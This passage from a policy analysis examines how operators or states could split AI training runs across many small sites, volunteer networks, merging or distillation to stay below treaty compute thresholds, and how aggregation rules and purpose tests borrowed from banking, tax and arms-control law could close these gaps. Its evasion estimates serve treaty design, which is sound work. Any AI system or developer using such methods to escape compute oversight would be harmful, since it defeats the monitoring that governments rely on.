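| What each site holds | FLOP per site per year | Sites for 10^24, before and after losses | Sites for 10^26, before and after losses |
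|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5 / 7 | 500 / 2,250 |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 / 3 | 250 / 950 |
| 6 GB200 chips, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^23 | 6 / 9 | 590 / 2,750 |
| 8 H100s, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^23 | 10 / 17 | 1,000 / 5,300 |

Halving the limit more than doubles the number of sites. If the drafters also halved the memory limit, the largest model at one site would shrink to about 45 billion parameters, which is too small to make good use of 10^24 FLOP. But inspectors would have to find sites half the size, and Scher and colleagues set the limit at sixteen partly because they thought lower limits would be increasingly infeasible to enforce.

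### Volunteer networks and linked campuses

This section has so far assumed that the evader is a single organisation with many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, reserve the word "distributed" for this case, in which one body coordinates the work. In "decentralised" training, a community contributes the chips and nobody is in charge. The methods are the same, but only distributed training has an obvious party that a treaty could hold responsible. If volunteers' machines coordinated directly with one another, there would be no operator whom a government could order to stop. Kryś and colleagues note that no training network worked this way by 2025, although some developers were aiming for it.

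In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest volunteer training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. Their compute had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends held, volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI concludes that volunteer training networks are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade, because their organisers would have to find the chips. It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, which at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It also compares them with the equipment behind Bitcoin, which is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre capable of a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run. From these comparisons, Epoch AI infers that volunteer networks could grow between 30-fold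 and 3,000-fold.

That is little reassurance for a treaty with a fixed limit. Covenant-72B already used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP at which the ban begins, and compute that grows twentyfold a year doubles in less than three months.

At the other extreme, companies could link a few huge data centres. Epoch AI planned a network of 23 sites beside American gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4. Dedicated fibre would let them synchronise at every step, without the low-communication methods. The network would add less than 1% to construction costs and at most five days to the run.

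Companies would build this way if they couldn't get enough electricity in one place, and Epoch AI expects them to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. It would be a poor means of evasion because the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, hold about 110,000 chips and do about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP of the work, which is above even the 10^27 cap in *Keep the Future Human*.

### The dispute over how much this matters

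*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a pessimistic case in which distributed training keeps scaling and governments could lose the ability to physically detect frontier runs within a decade. Rahman concludes that an evader could already exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold using sites too small to need registering. The extra cost of splitting a run this way makes no commercial sense today, but Rahman thinks developers might pay it if regulation left them no other option.

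In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train frontier models, and that governments can track those companies' chip purchases regardless of how many buildings house the chips. They also expect large fibre projects to reveal linked sites. Kryś and colleagues likewise expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, because low-communication training lets developers spread their chips across sites but doesn't reduce the number they need. They think these methods make it much more feasible to split a run to avoid oversight, but they are unsure how likely anyone is to try.

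Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides use different benchmarks. Heim and Pilz are discussing frontier models, and the estimates support their view. Matching Grok 4 in a year would take about 2,500 sites of sixteen H100s before losses, or about 16,000 after losses are included using Epoch AI's rule. Rahman is discussing fixed thresholds, and reaching the lowest takes two sites and $1.6 million. The argument about fibre also fails for runs of that size, since Covenant-72B's participants used ordinary internet connections.

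MIRI considers a secret network highly unlikely to last, partly because technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites and any technician might report it. This argument has the same limitation, because it is persuasive for a hidden frontier project but much less so for one with seven sites and a handful of trusted staff.

The two sides also differ on how many chips a register could miss. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The 500 sites that could reach 10^26 FLOP before losses would together need 8,000, or 0.05% of that stock. A register that missed one chip in a thousand would miss about 15,700, nearly twice what the network needs, although the evader would still have to gather them.

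Reinforcement learning could weaken the optimists' case further. Rahman modelled only pretraining, the hardest stage to split. Transformer's article acknowledges that a shift towards reinforcement learning might remove the need for the large facilities and fibre links that governments can see.

Algorithmic progress may matter most in the long run. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that recent data suggest the compute needed for a given capability is falling much faster than the historical rate of threefold a year, and that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor sites of sixteen H100s. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, or 500 such sites running for a year, before losses. After three years of threefold annual improvement, 19 sites would be enough. If the treaty's research restrictions held software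 progress to 50% a year, as Rahman assumes, it would still take about 150. That eightfold difference is larger than the loss Epoch AI expects from spreading a run over 10,000 sites.

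## Rules for counting separate pieces as one run

An aggregation rule adds up connected activities before comparing the total with a threshold. It applies whether or not anyone meant to stay below the threshold, so an inspector only has to show that the activities are connected. For example, seven sites with sixteen H100s each would count as one cluster of 112 if they trained the same model.

An aggregation rule needs a unit to count, such as dollars, days or FLOP. It must also define what makes two pieces part of one whole, the period over which pieces are added up, and which person or state is responsible for the total. A gap in any one of these is enough to let someone evade the rule.

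### Cash deposits and building sites

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To stop customers from avoiding a report by making two deposits of $6,000, the regulation sets out when several transactions count as one (FindLaw, *§ 31.1010.313 Aggregation*). They do if the bank knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totalled separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal don't require a report.

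Cash transactions are added together when the same person is behind them. Splitting them between a bank's domestic branches doesn't prevent this, because the rule's first paragraph, in eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, treats those branches as one institution. But the bank has to know about the transactions for them to be combined. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered the case of a customer who gave cash to one agent of a money-transfer company and then $7,000 to another on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the company knew about both. FinCEN began its answer with the rule that an institution must file a report if it knows that the total exceeds $10,000. It is harder for a casino to claim it didn't know, because under CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a copy of the casino rule, a casino is deemed to know whatever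 its employees learn on the job, including from its books and logs.

The period is short, so a customer who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday never reaches the threshold. Only the separate crime of structuring covers those deposits, and it depends on the customer's purpose. A time window like this would be useless for AI training, because a developer can pause a training run and resume it later without losing progress. If a treaty limited compute per year, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP in December and another 9 × 10^23 FLOP in January.

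Tax law has a similar problem with construction. Under many tax treaties, a foreign builder owes local tax on a project only if it lasts more than twelve months. A company could avoid the tax by splitting a 20-month project between two subsidiaries that work for ten months each. Article 14 of the OECD's multilateral tax convention, a 2016 agreement that modifies many bilateral tax treaties at once, adds such periods together. According to the text on Tax Management India, this applies when "closely related" enterprises carry out connected work at the same site for periods of more than 30 days each. The test thus combines place, type of work and common ownership, but a rule for AI could not require the same place, since an evader would use different ones.

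The 30-day minimum exempts a company that sends a crew for a week. It leaves only a small loophole, because a builder would need more than a dozen related companies to keep each one's share of a year-long project below the minimum. Exempting small pieces is more dangerous in AI. If a rule exempted sites with fewer than eight H100s, twelve sites with seven each could still perform 10^24 FLOP in a year.

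### Nuclear explosions and exempted nuclear material

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union capped nuclear weapons tests at 150 kilotons, but the cap did not cover nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. The Ford administration's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that the test treaty would have been incomplete without a second treaty, which set the same limit for any single peaceful explosion. The second treaty kept either side from evading the cap by calling a weapons test an engineering project.

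The second agreement, the *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* (1976), has a separate rule for groups. Two or more explosions form a group if no more than five seconds pass between one and the next, and if straight lines of at most 40 kilometres each can connect all the explosion points. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify and measure each explosion in it. No group may exceed 1,500 kilotons. The original version of the *Protocol to the Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* also limited groups above 500 kilotons to five explosions.

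This definition links explosives in a chain, so ten explosives placed 40 kilometres apart in a line form one group, although the first and last are 360 kilometres apart. A rule for AI training needs the same feature, which would link all of Covenant-72B's participants through their shared cloud storage service.

Another strength is that the other side can check distances and times with instruments. The treaty's current protocol allows that side to set up a local seismic network to count the explosions in any group above 150 kilotons. But explosions six seconds apart are not a group, and the treaty sets no limit on their total yield. Its drafters could accept this because they were presumably worried that a large explosion might be hidden among small ones. Ten 100-kiloton explosions don't amount to a test of a one-megaton weapon, but a training run split into ten parts can still produce the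 whole model.

A third approach caps the total, whether or not the pieces are linked. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspections in most countries on a model agreement, INFCIRC/153. A state may ask the agency to exempt small amounts of nuclear material from inspection, but paragraph 37 limits the total exempted in the whole country at any time to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. Enriched uranium is weighted by its enrichment, so a kilogram at 20% uses 200 grams of the allowance and a kilogram at 4% uses only 8 grams. H100-equivalents similarly put different chips on one scale.

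Under this rule, a few grams of plutonium at a hospital and a few at a university count towards the same one-kilogram limit, even if the two are unconnected. The limit is also low enough to be safe, because a state that gathered all its exempted plutonium would have at most an eighth of the 8 kilograms that the IAEA uses as its working figure for a bomb.

A national ceiling on chips at undeclared sites would likewise spare inspectors from proving that any two sites work together, but it would be very hard to set. Eighty H100s can perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, so a ceiling with the same eightfold margin would be ten chips for an entire country. A ceiling of 800 chips would not protect the 10^24 limit, but it would keep a country's hidden capacity to about 10^25 FLOP a year. Either ceiling would require someone to count the chips. The IAEA knows how much material it has exempted because states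 must request exemptions, but the MIRI draft exempts small sites automatically and leaves no record of them.

### How Zapad-2017 stayed under the limit

The Vienna Document is an agreement on military transparency between European, North American and Central Asian states. Its 2011 version requires a state to announce a land exercise of 9,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead, and to invite foreign observers if the exercise involves 13,000 or more. The count covers forces engaged in the same exercise activity under a single operational command.

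In September 2017, Russia and Belarus held the Zapad-2017 exercise and put its size at 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required observers. Western governments believed the true number was several times higher, and some estimates reached 100,000. The higher figures included manoeuvres that Russia held elsewhere at about the same time and described as separate exercises. Analysts disagreed about which of these to include, so the estimates varied widely and could not settle the dispute.

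The Vienna Document's test for linking manoeuvres was weak because it depended on whether they had a single command. The state that holds the exercise controls the orders and organisation charts that determine this, so it can give each part its own name, plan and commander. Other states may be able to count tanks from satellites, but they can't see who reports to whom, and the Vienna Document has no court to decide the matter.

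If an AI treaty added sites together only when they belonged to "a single project" or had "a single operator", a developer could avoid the rule by setting up a separate project for each site, with its own manager and budget. The wording needs at least one link between sites that doesn't depend on how the developer organises itself. The model's parameters are the obvious candidate, because if the work of two sites ends up in the same parameters, both sites helped to train the same model.

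### How European and Californian law count compute

The EU's approach comes close to this. Its AI Act refers to "cumulative" training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out what that includes. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They count everything from the large pre-training run onward as part of the same model, including whatever the provider does to it later, or has others do on the provider's behalf, however long after release.

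Providers generally have to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider merges several models or starts from existing parameters, it must add the compute used to produce those models or parameters. Compute used to generate training text with another model also counts, unless the text is publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. The Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. It also excludes the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from another's outputs.

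Counting the computation used to generate training data can greatly increase a run's total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the learning step would miss 99.8% of the computation. The MIRI draft's broad definition of a training run leaves room for dispute about whether generating data counts.

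Erben and colleagues would include computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's games. They would therefore exclude the computation another model used to write a dataset that could train any number of models, while the Commission would include it if the dataset were private. Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out smaller operations that together make up less than 20% of the total.

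The Commission allows an error of 30% in a provider's estimate. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. That matters little when crossing the threshold brings extra duties, but a ban would need a tighter margin.

The counting is looser when another company modifies the model. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If the three companies in the earlier chain, which each train a model and sell it on, used ten times the compute, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. No one would have to notify the Commission, because the first company would stay below the threshold and neither of the others would add close to a third. If the "original model" is whatever version a firm started from, nine firms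 could each add 30% and raise the total tenfold in this way. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, a fallback that a treaty relying on compute alone would lack.

California's SB 53 also counts later stages towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, was narrower. Fine-tuning mattered only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have stopped just short of the limit, then continued training and called it fine-tuning.

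SB 53 is less clear about who is responsible for the total. It defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. If a company buys a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and trains it with another 10^25, the result is a frontier model. Whether the buyer is a frontier developer depends on whether it has "used" the seller's compute, and the definition could be read either way. SB 53 also doesn't mention synthetic data, merging or distillation.

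### Fine-tuning and model reuse

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) looked for ways to gain capability without passing a compute threshold. When they wrote, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted toward this threshold, so a developer could have trained a model to just below it and then continued training the model as "fine-tuning".

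They didn't want to count all fine-tuning, because it is extremely common and usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They propose counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They derived this from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how a model's loss falls as compute grows. Measured losses varied by about 1%, so they took a 2% improvement as the smallest they could reliably detect. Loss in that study falls roughly with compute to the power of 0.15, so the compute must grow by a factor of

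0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4%, which they rounded up. This is an average for general-purpose training, and they acknowledge exceptions. One method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

If training above 10^24 FLOP were banned, a 15% allowance for fine-tuning would let a developer take a model from just below the limit to about 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP. This excess is modest and can't grow, because Pistillo and Villalobos apply the 15% to all fine-tuning combined. The Commission's allowance of a third is riskier, mainly because each new company gets its own allowance.

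Pistillo and Villalobos also examined three ways of using an old model to train a new one. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. Kickstarting is similar, but the student can surpass the teacher. "Reincarnation" uses earlier agents to speed up reinforcement learning. A developer might secretly train a teacher above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell only a student that stays below. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulating every student whose teacher exceeded the threshold, and setting a threshold ten times lower for any model made by these methods, because they estimate that reuse can save up to 90% of the compute.

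The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. The kickstarting result, a 9.6-fold reduction in training steps, comes from reinforcement learning agents, not language models. Some of the distillation examples show only that the student was smaller than its teacher, not that it saved compute. In one comparison of distilled and ordinary language models, the best students needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher.

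Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust the thresholds for two other techniques. The first, model expansion, uses a small trained model as part of a larger one, which saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The second lets a finished model compute for longer on each request. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can match the effect of about 100 times more training.

These adjustments serve a different purpose from aggregation. With model expansion, an aggregation rule can add the small model's training to the large one's to get the true total. Any remaining advantage is an efficiency gain, like any other improvement in algorithms. A treaty that corrected for each such gain would need an agreed discount for every technique, and the parties would constantly argue over its numerical limit. Lowering the whole threshold as methods improve would be simpler.

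### One operator, four training jobs

This example shows how much the definition of a run matters. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^24 FLOP. An operator trains a base model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and sends copies to three sites. Each site then uses another 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train its copy on different material. The operator can then combine the results in one of two ways.

The first is to average the three sets of parameters into one model. This takes negligible computation, and it can work because the copies share a starting point. The second is to keep the three models separate and have them generate text for a new student model. Suppose generating the text takes 10^23 FLOP and training the student takes 2 × 10^23.

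| What counts as one run | Highest count with merging | Highest count with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Each training job on its own | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| All training behind a model's parameters, plus private generated data | 1.2 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^23 |
| The same, plus the training of any teachers | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |

If each job counts separately, the operator never comes close to the limit. The second definition, which roughly follows the Commission's guidelines, catches the merged model. It misses the student, whose own count is only 3 × 10^23, and each of the three teachers stands at 6 × 10^23. Only the third definition catches both. (The MIRI draft's lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training might stop the operator earlier, but only if the three sites' work counted as post-training and not as more pre-training.)

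Erben and colleagues note that merging two independently trained models adds up their compute without a proportional gain in capability, and they worry that strict counting could discourage a useful technique. Under a ban, strict counting would forbid some merged models that are weaker than their totals suggest. Counting the models separately would be worse, because there is no clear line between merging and ordinary distributed training. With DiLoCo, sites average their parameters every 500 steps, and in this example they do so once at the end. If a treaty treated sites as linked only when they exchanged data at least once a week, operators could avoid the rule by exchanging it every eight days. A count based on the final parameters gives the same total however often the sites communicate.

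Under the third definition, a university that trained a tiny model on a few pages of output from DeepSeek-V3, a public model about three times over the limit, would inherit all of that model's compute and break the ban. A treaty could avoid this by counting a teacher's training only if the same operator, or someone acting for it, trained the teacher after the agreement took effect. The student in the example would still count as 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but the university would be responsible only for the compute it used itself. An operator could try to evade this rule by having a nominally independent firm train the teacher, so the treaty would also need good rules about ownership.

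### Who adds up the pieces

Only someone who can see all the pieces can calculate these totals. The owner of a small site may know as little about the other sites as the two money-transfer agents knew about each other. The operator does know about them, and European law places the duty on the operator. When a consortium develops a model, the Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. This would cover a volunteer network with an organiser, such as Covenant-72B's, but not a network that nobody runs. But EU duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which a secret developer might never do. The nuclear agreements make the state responsible, so a government can't excuse itself by blaming a domestic company.

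A treaty body could add up the pieces of a split run itself if it received reports on runs well below the limit. The MIRI draft requires reports on runs of 10^22 FLOP or more, a hundredth of the limit, which sixteen H100s can reach in about 18 days of 16-bit training. If each site's share of a larger run also had to be reported from that level, an operator would need to split the run into at least a hundred pieces to reach the limit without filing any reports. An operator using fewer pieces could avoid reporting only by hiding some of them, which would itself be a violation.

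## Purpose tests in financial and tax law

A purpose test applies to people who arrange their affairs to stay below a threshold. It can cover cases that an aggregation rule leaves out, such as cash deposits of $9,000 on two successive days, but someone has to establish why the depositor acted that way. American banking law has had such a test since 1986. The government lost a case over it in the Supreme Court, Congress quickly reversed the effect of that ruling, and an audit criticized how investigators used the test.

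### The crime of structuring

Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Treasury could have required customers to report too but chose not to, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). A customer who split a deposit in two therefore broke no reporting duty of his own, and prosecutors had to rely on more general laws. One made it a crime to conceal a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device", and another covered anyone who caused someone else to commit an offence.

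Courts disagreed about whether these laws applied. In 1983, a federal appeals court accepted the concealment charge against a man accused of moving about $185,200 through some 21 cashier's cheques (cheques drawn on a bank's own funds), each under $10,000 and some in false names. In 1985 and 1986, three appeals decisions went the other way, holding that customers had no duty to avoid structuring or that only limited forms of it were criminal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring* explains that these rulings made it hard to prosecute people who laundered drug money in this way. Congress responded in October 1986 by creating a specific offence, section 5324 of title 31.

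The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids three acts when done "for the purpose of evading" the reports: causing a bank not to file a report, causing it to file a false or incomplete one, and structuring a transaction. It also forbids attempting to structure a transaction or helping someone else do so. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender was also breaking another federal law or the structuring was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

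TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out the three elements of a structuring offence in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017). The government must prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew that banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. The source of the money is not an element, so having earned it legally is no defence. A shopkeeper who splits honest takings to avoid a report commits the same offence as a drug dealer who splits drug money, because both deprive the government of the report.

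In 1986 a Senate committee gave the example of someone with $18,000 in cash who buys two $9,000 cheques at different banks or on different days. This is an offence only if the aim is to prevent a report. Splitting $2,000 into four parts is never an offence, because the whole sum would not have required a report. A purpose test for AI training would likewise need to cover only runs that would reach the threshold if they were not split. An operator who divides a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP among five sites has not evaded a ban that begins at 10^24 FLOP.

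### What Ratzlaf had to know

In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 playing blackjack at a Nevada casino. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. An official told him the casino would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's cheque for the full amount without a report. A casino employee took him to nearby banks. The banks had the same reporting duty, so he went from one to another buying cheques for $9,500 each, and used them to pay off $76,000 of his debt.

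At Ratzlaf's trial, the judge told the jury that the government had to prove he knew of the banks' reporting duty and had tried to evade it, but not that he knew structuring was illegal. The jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in January 1994 by five votes to four. At the time, the penalties applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading reports, so the majority reasoned that "willfully" had to add something, and held that the defendant must also have known that structuring was unlawful.

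Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, argued that people may split cash for reasons that are not obviously wicked. A shop owner might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she thinks large reports invite a tax audit. Other people might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. Ginsburg also cited an 1873 decision about a two-cent tax on cheques of $20 or more, in which the Court said that a man had a legal right to pay a $20 debt with two $10 cheques.

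Justice Blackmun, dissenting, replied that the tax system can tolerate some avoidance without its purpose being defeated, but that evading a reporting rule defeats the rule's purpose completely, because it exists only to provide information. He added that a person with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits would not be structuring. His distinction matters for an AI agreement because the duty to declare sites is also a reporting rule. If a lab cuts its cluster from 24 H100s to 16 to avoid declaring it, the lab does less of what the agreement regulates, but splitting the 24 evenly between two buildings only withholds the information.

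The majority expected juries to infer knowledge of the law from a defendant's conduct. But according to the Department of Justice, investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision. People with earlier convictions also filed a large number of petitions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement for structuring in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have only had to prove that a defendant meant to evade the reports, which in practice includes proving that the defendant knew about them.

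A treaty that forbids "deliberate" or "wilful" splitting would invite the same dispute over a single word. The drafters could avoid it by specifying that intent to stay below the threshold is enough, whether or not the operator believed splitting was allowed.

### What the audit of seizures found

Besides prosecuting people for structuring, the government can take the money involved through civil forfeiture, which doesn't require a conviction. Investigators can seize an account only after a judge finds probable cause. To keep the money, the government must then show that a violation is more likely than not.

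TIGTA examined how the IRS had used this power between 2012 and 2014. It drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in which structuring was the main ground for a civil seizure. Five did not qualify, and in another 23 the auditors could not tell from the files where the money came from or whether it was linked to other illegal activity. In 252 of the remaining 278 cases, or 91%, they found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had used it for other illegal activity. Most of these owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and petrol stations. The IRS established tax violations in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million.

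Investigators relied mainly on patterns in the bank records. TIGTA could examine the grounds for seizure in 235 cases. In 89% of them, the investigators listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and in 86% they listed transactions on consecutive days. Some of the patterns were poor evidence, because in 29% of the cases the same customers had also made cash transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. There were signs in only 3% of the cases that investigators had interviewed the owner before the seizure and used the answers to justify it.

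The interviews usually came afterwards. TIGTA read the records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them the owner knew about the reporting rule and admitted keeping transactions below $10,000. Many of these people had probably committed the offence as section 5324 defines it. But 54 owners gave explanations that TIGTA considered reasonable, for example that their insurance did not cover larger amounts of cash. The auditors could confirm in only 11 of those cases that investigators had considered or checked the explanation.

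The agencies also had a financial interest in the outcome. State and local police forces that took part in an investigation could receive up to 80% of the money it brought in. Few owners fought back, and only one of the 252 took a case to judgment. She won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

Andrew Clyde, who owned the gun shop Clyde Armory in Georgia, was one of the business owners affected. The IRS seized nearly $940,000 from his account in 2013 because he regularly deposited large amounts of cash from the business, according to Ripon Advance, which cites his congressman's office. The IRS never charged him with a crime. The Institute for Justice (2019), a campaign group that has sued the IRS over such seizures, describes two other owners who recovered their money only after years of legal proceedings.

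Richard Weber, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation, replied that his division had never broken the structuring laws, which do not distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money (Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*). He was right about the law, which is why the audit is useful to a treaty drafter. The investigators had mostly found people who did avoid reports, but few of them appear to have had a crime to hide, even though the purpose of requiring reports was to catch criminals.

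The IRS had already changed its policy in October 2014, the first month of fiscal year 2015. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal year 2014 to 22 in fiscal year 2015. Congress wrote the change into law in 2019 with the *Taxpayer First Act*, which lets the IRS seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another crime. The IRS must try to notify owners within 30 days. If an owner asks for a court hearing within 30 days of that notice, the IRS must return the money unless the court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The Act restricts only seizures by the IRS and leaves the offence unchanged, so prosecutors can still charge someone for structuring legally earned money.

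An AI agreement could likewise make the penalty for evasion depend on whether it served a second, more serious violation. If a weather company splits a 24-chip cluster between two buildings to avoid the paperwork of declaring it, the company has evaded the duty to declare, and a modest penalty would be appropriate. The agreement could reserve its most severe responses for operators who split a cluster to hide a forbidden training run.

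The House Financial Services Committee (2026) complains that the $10,000 cash threshold has not changed in more than fifty years, although that sum in 1970 had the purchasing power of roughly $80,000 today. Banks filed about 21.5 million reports in 2025, and a government audit in 2024 found that law enforcement agencies had looked at only 5.4% of such reports. The director of FinCEN has suggested that officials may take steps to raise the threshold (Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). A low threshold gives more ordinary people a reason to avoid it, and a purpose test makes those who do so offenders. The limit of sixteen H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft could cause the same problem, because it affects few private owners while that many chips cost $500,000 but would affect many more if the price fell to $50,000.

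### Three general rules against tax avoidance

Tax authorities face a wider range of schemes than banks do. Many countries therefore have general anti-avoidance rules, which let the authority cancel the tax benefit of an arrangement that complies with the specific rules. The usual consequence is a larger tax bill, so these rules can require weaker proof of purpose than a criminal law does.

**The principal purpose test.** Many tax treaties reduce the tax that one country charges on dividends paid to residents of the other. A company in a third country might set up a shell firm there just to get the lower rate. The OECD's multilateral tax convention, which also contains the rule on split building contracts, denies the benefit in such cases under Article 7. The tax authority has to show that it is "reasonable to conclude", from all the facts and circumstances, that obtaining the benefit was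 one of the principal purposes of the arrangement, but it doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. The taxpayer can still keep the benefit by establishing that granting it accords with the object and purpose of the treaty.

The OECD's commentary on its model tax treaty warns authorities not to assume such a purpose lightly, but they may infer it when the treaty benefit is the only reasonable explanation for an arrangement. In one of the commentary's examples, a manufacturer wants lower production costs and finds three equally suitable countries for a factory. It picks the only one with a tax treaty with its home country. The company chose that country because of the treaty, but its principal purposes were to expand and to cut costs, so it keeps the benefit. By the same reasoning, an AI company that needed a second data centre could choose the country with the lightest inspections and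 still pass the test.

**The EU's rule on non-genuine arrangements.** Article 6 of the EU's 2016 Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive applies to an arrangement if a main purpose was to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the object or purpose of the law. The arrangement must also be "non-genuine", meaning it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". As evidence, an authority might point to a subsidiary with no staff, no office and no power to decide what happens to the money that passes through it. An arrangement is non-genuine only "to the extent" that it lacks such reasons, so the authority can disregard one artificial step and accept the rest.

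The EU's Court of Justice has limited how far a government can shift the burden of proof to the taxpayer. In *Eqiom* (2017), the Court considered a French rule that denied a tax exemption on certain dividends if residents of non-EU countries controlled the parent company. The company could keep the exemption only by proving that tax was not a principal purpose of its chain of ownership. The Court rejected the rule because it did not require the French authorities to offer even initial evidence of abuse.

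**The UK's double reasonableness test.** Under the Finance Act 2013, the tax authority, HMRC, must show that it would be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of an arrangement, and then that the arrangement is abusive, meaning that it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". HMRC therefore loses if a reasonable person could defend the arrangement, even if most people would disagree. The Act lists relevant circumstances, such as whether the results fit the policy behind the tax rules, whether the scheme has contrived or abnormal steps, and whether it exploits a shortcoming in the law.

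HMRC bears the burden of proof on both points. Before using the rule, it must also obtain an opinion from members of an independent advisory panel. HMRC need not follow the opinion, but a court must take it into account. These requirements protect taxpayers from officials who mistake an unfamiliar arrangement for an abusive one, and they limit the rule to the most blatant schemes.

Under all three rules, the authority can rely on what the taxpayer did and does not need a confession or an incriminating email. Useful facts include the order and timing of the steps, their costs, and whether the arrangement would make sense without the tax benefit. An inspector could ask for similar facts about a split training run. An operator who divided a 64-chip cluster among four buildings a week before the agreement took effect would look more suspicious than one who had rented the same four buildings for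 years.

### Looking for the purpose of a state

When someone deposits $9,500 in cash, a court can consider what that person knew and wanted, but a state's ministries, armed forces and agencies may want different things. For example, a science ministry might fund ten university clusters to support research in poorer regions, and military officials might then arrange for the clusters to train one large model together. The ministry's purpose was innocent but the officials' was not, so under a rule about "the purpose of the state", each side in a dispute could cite different documents.

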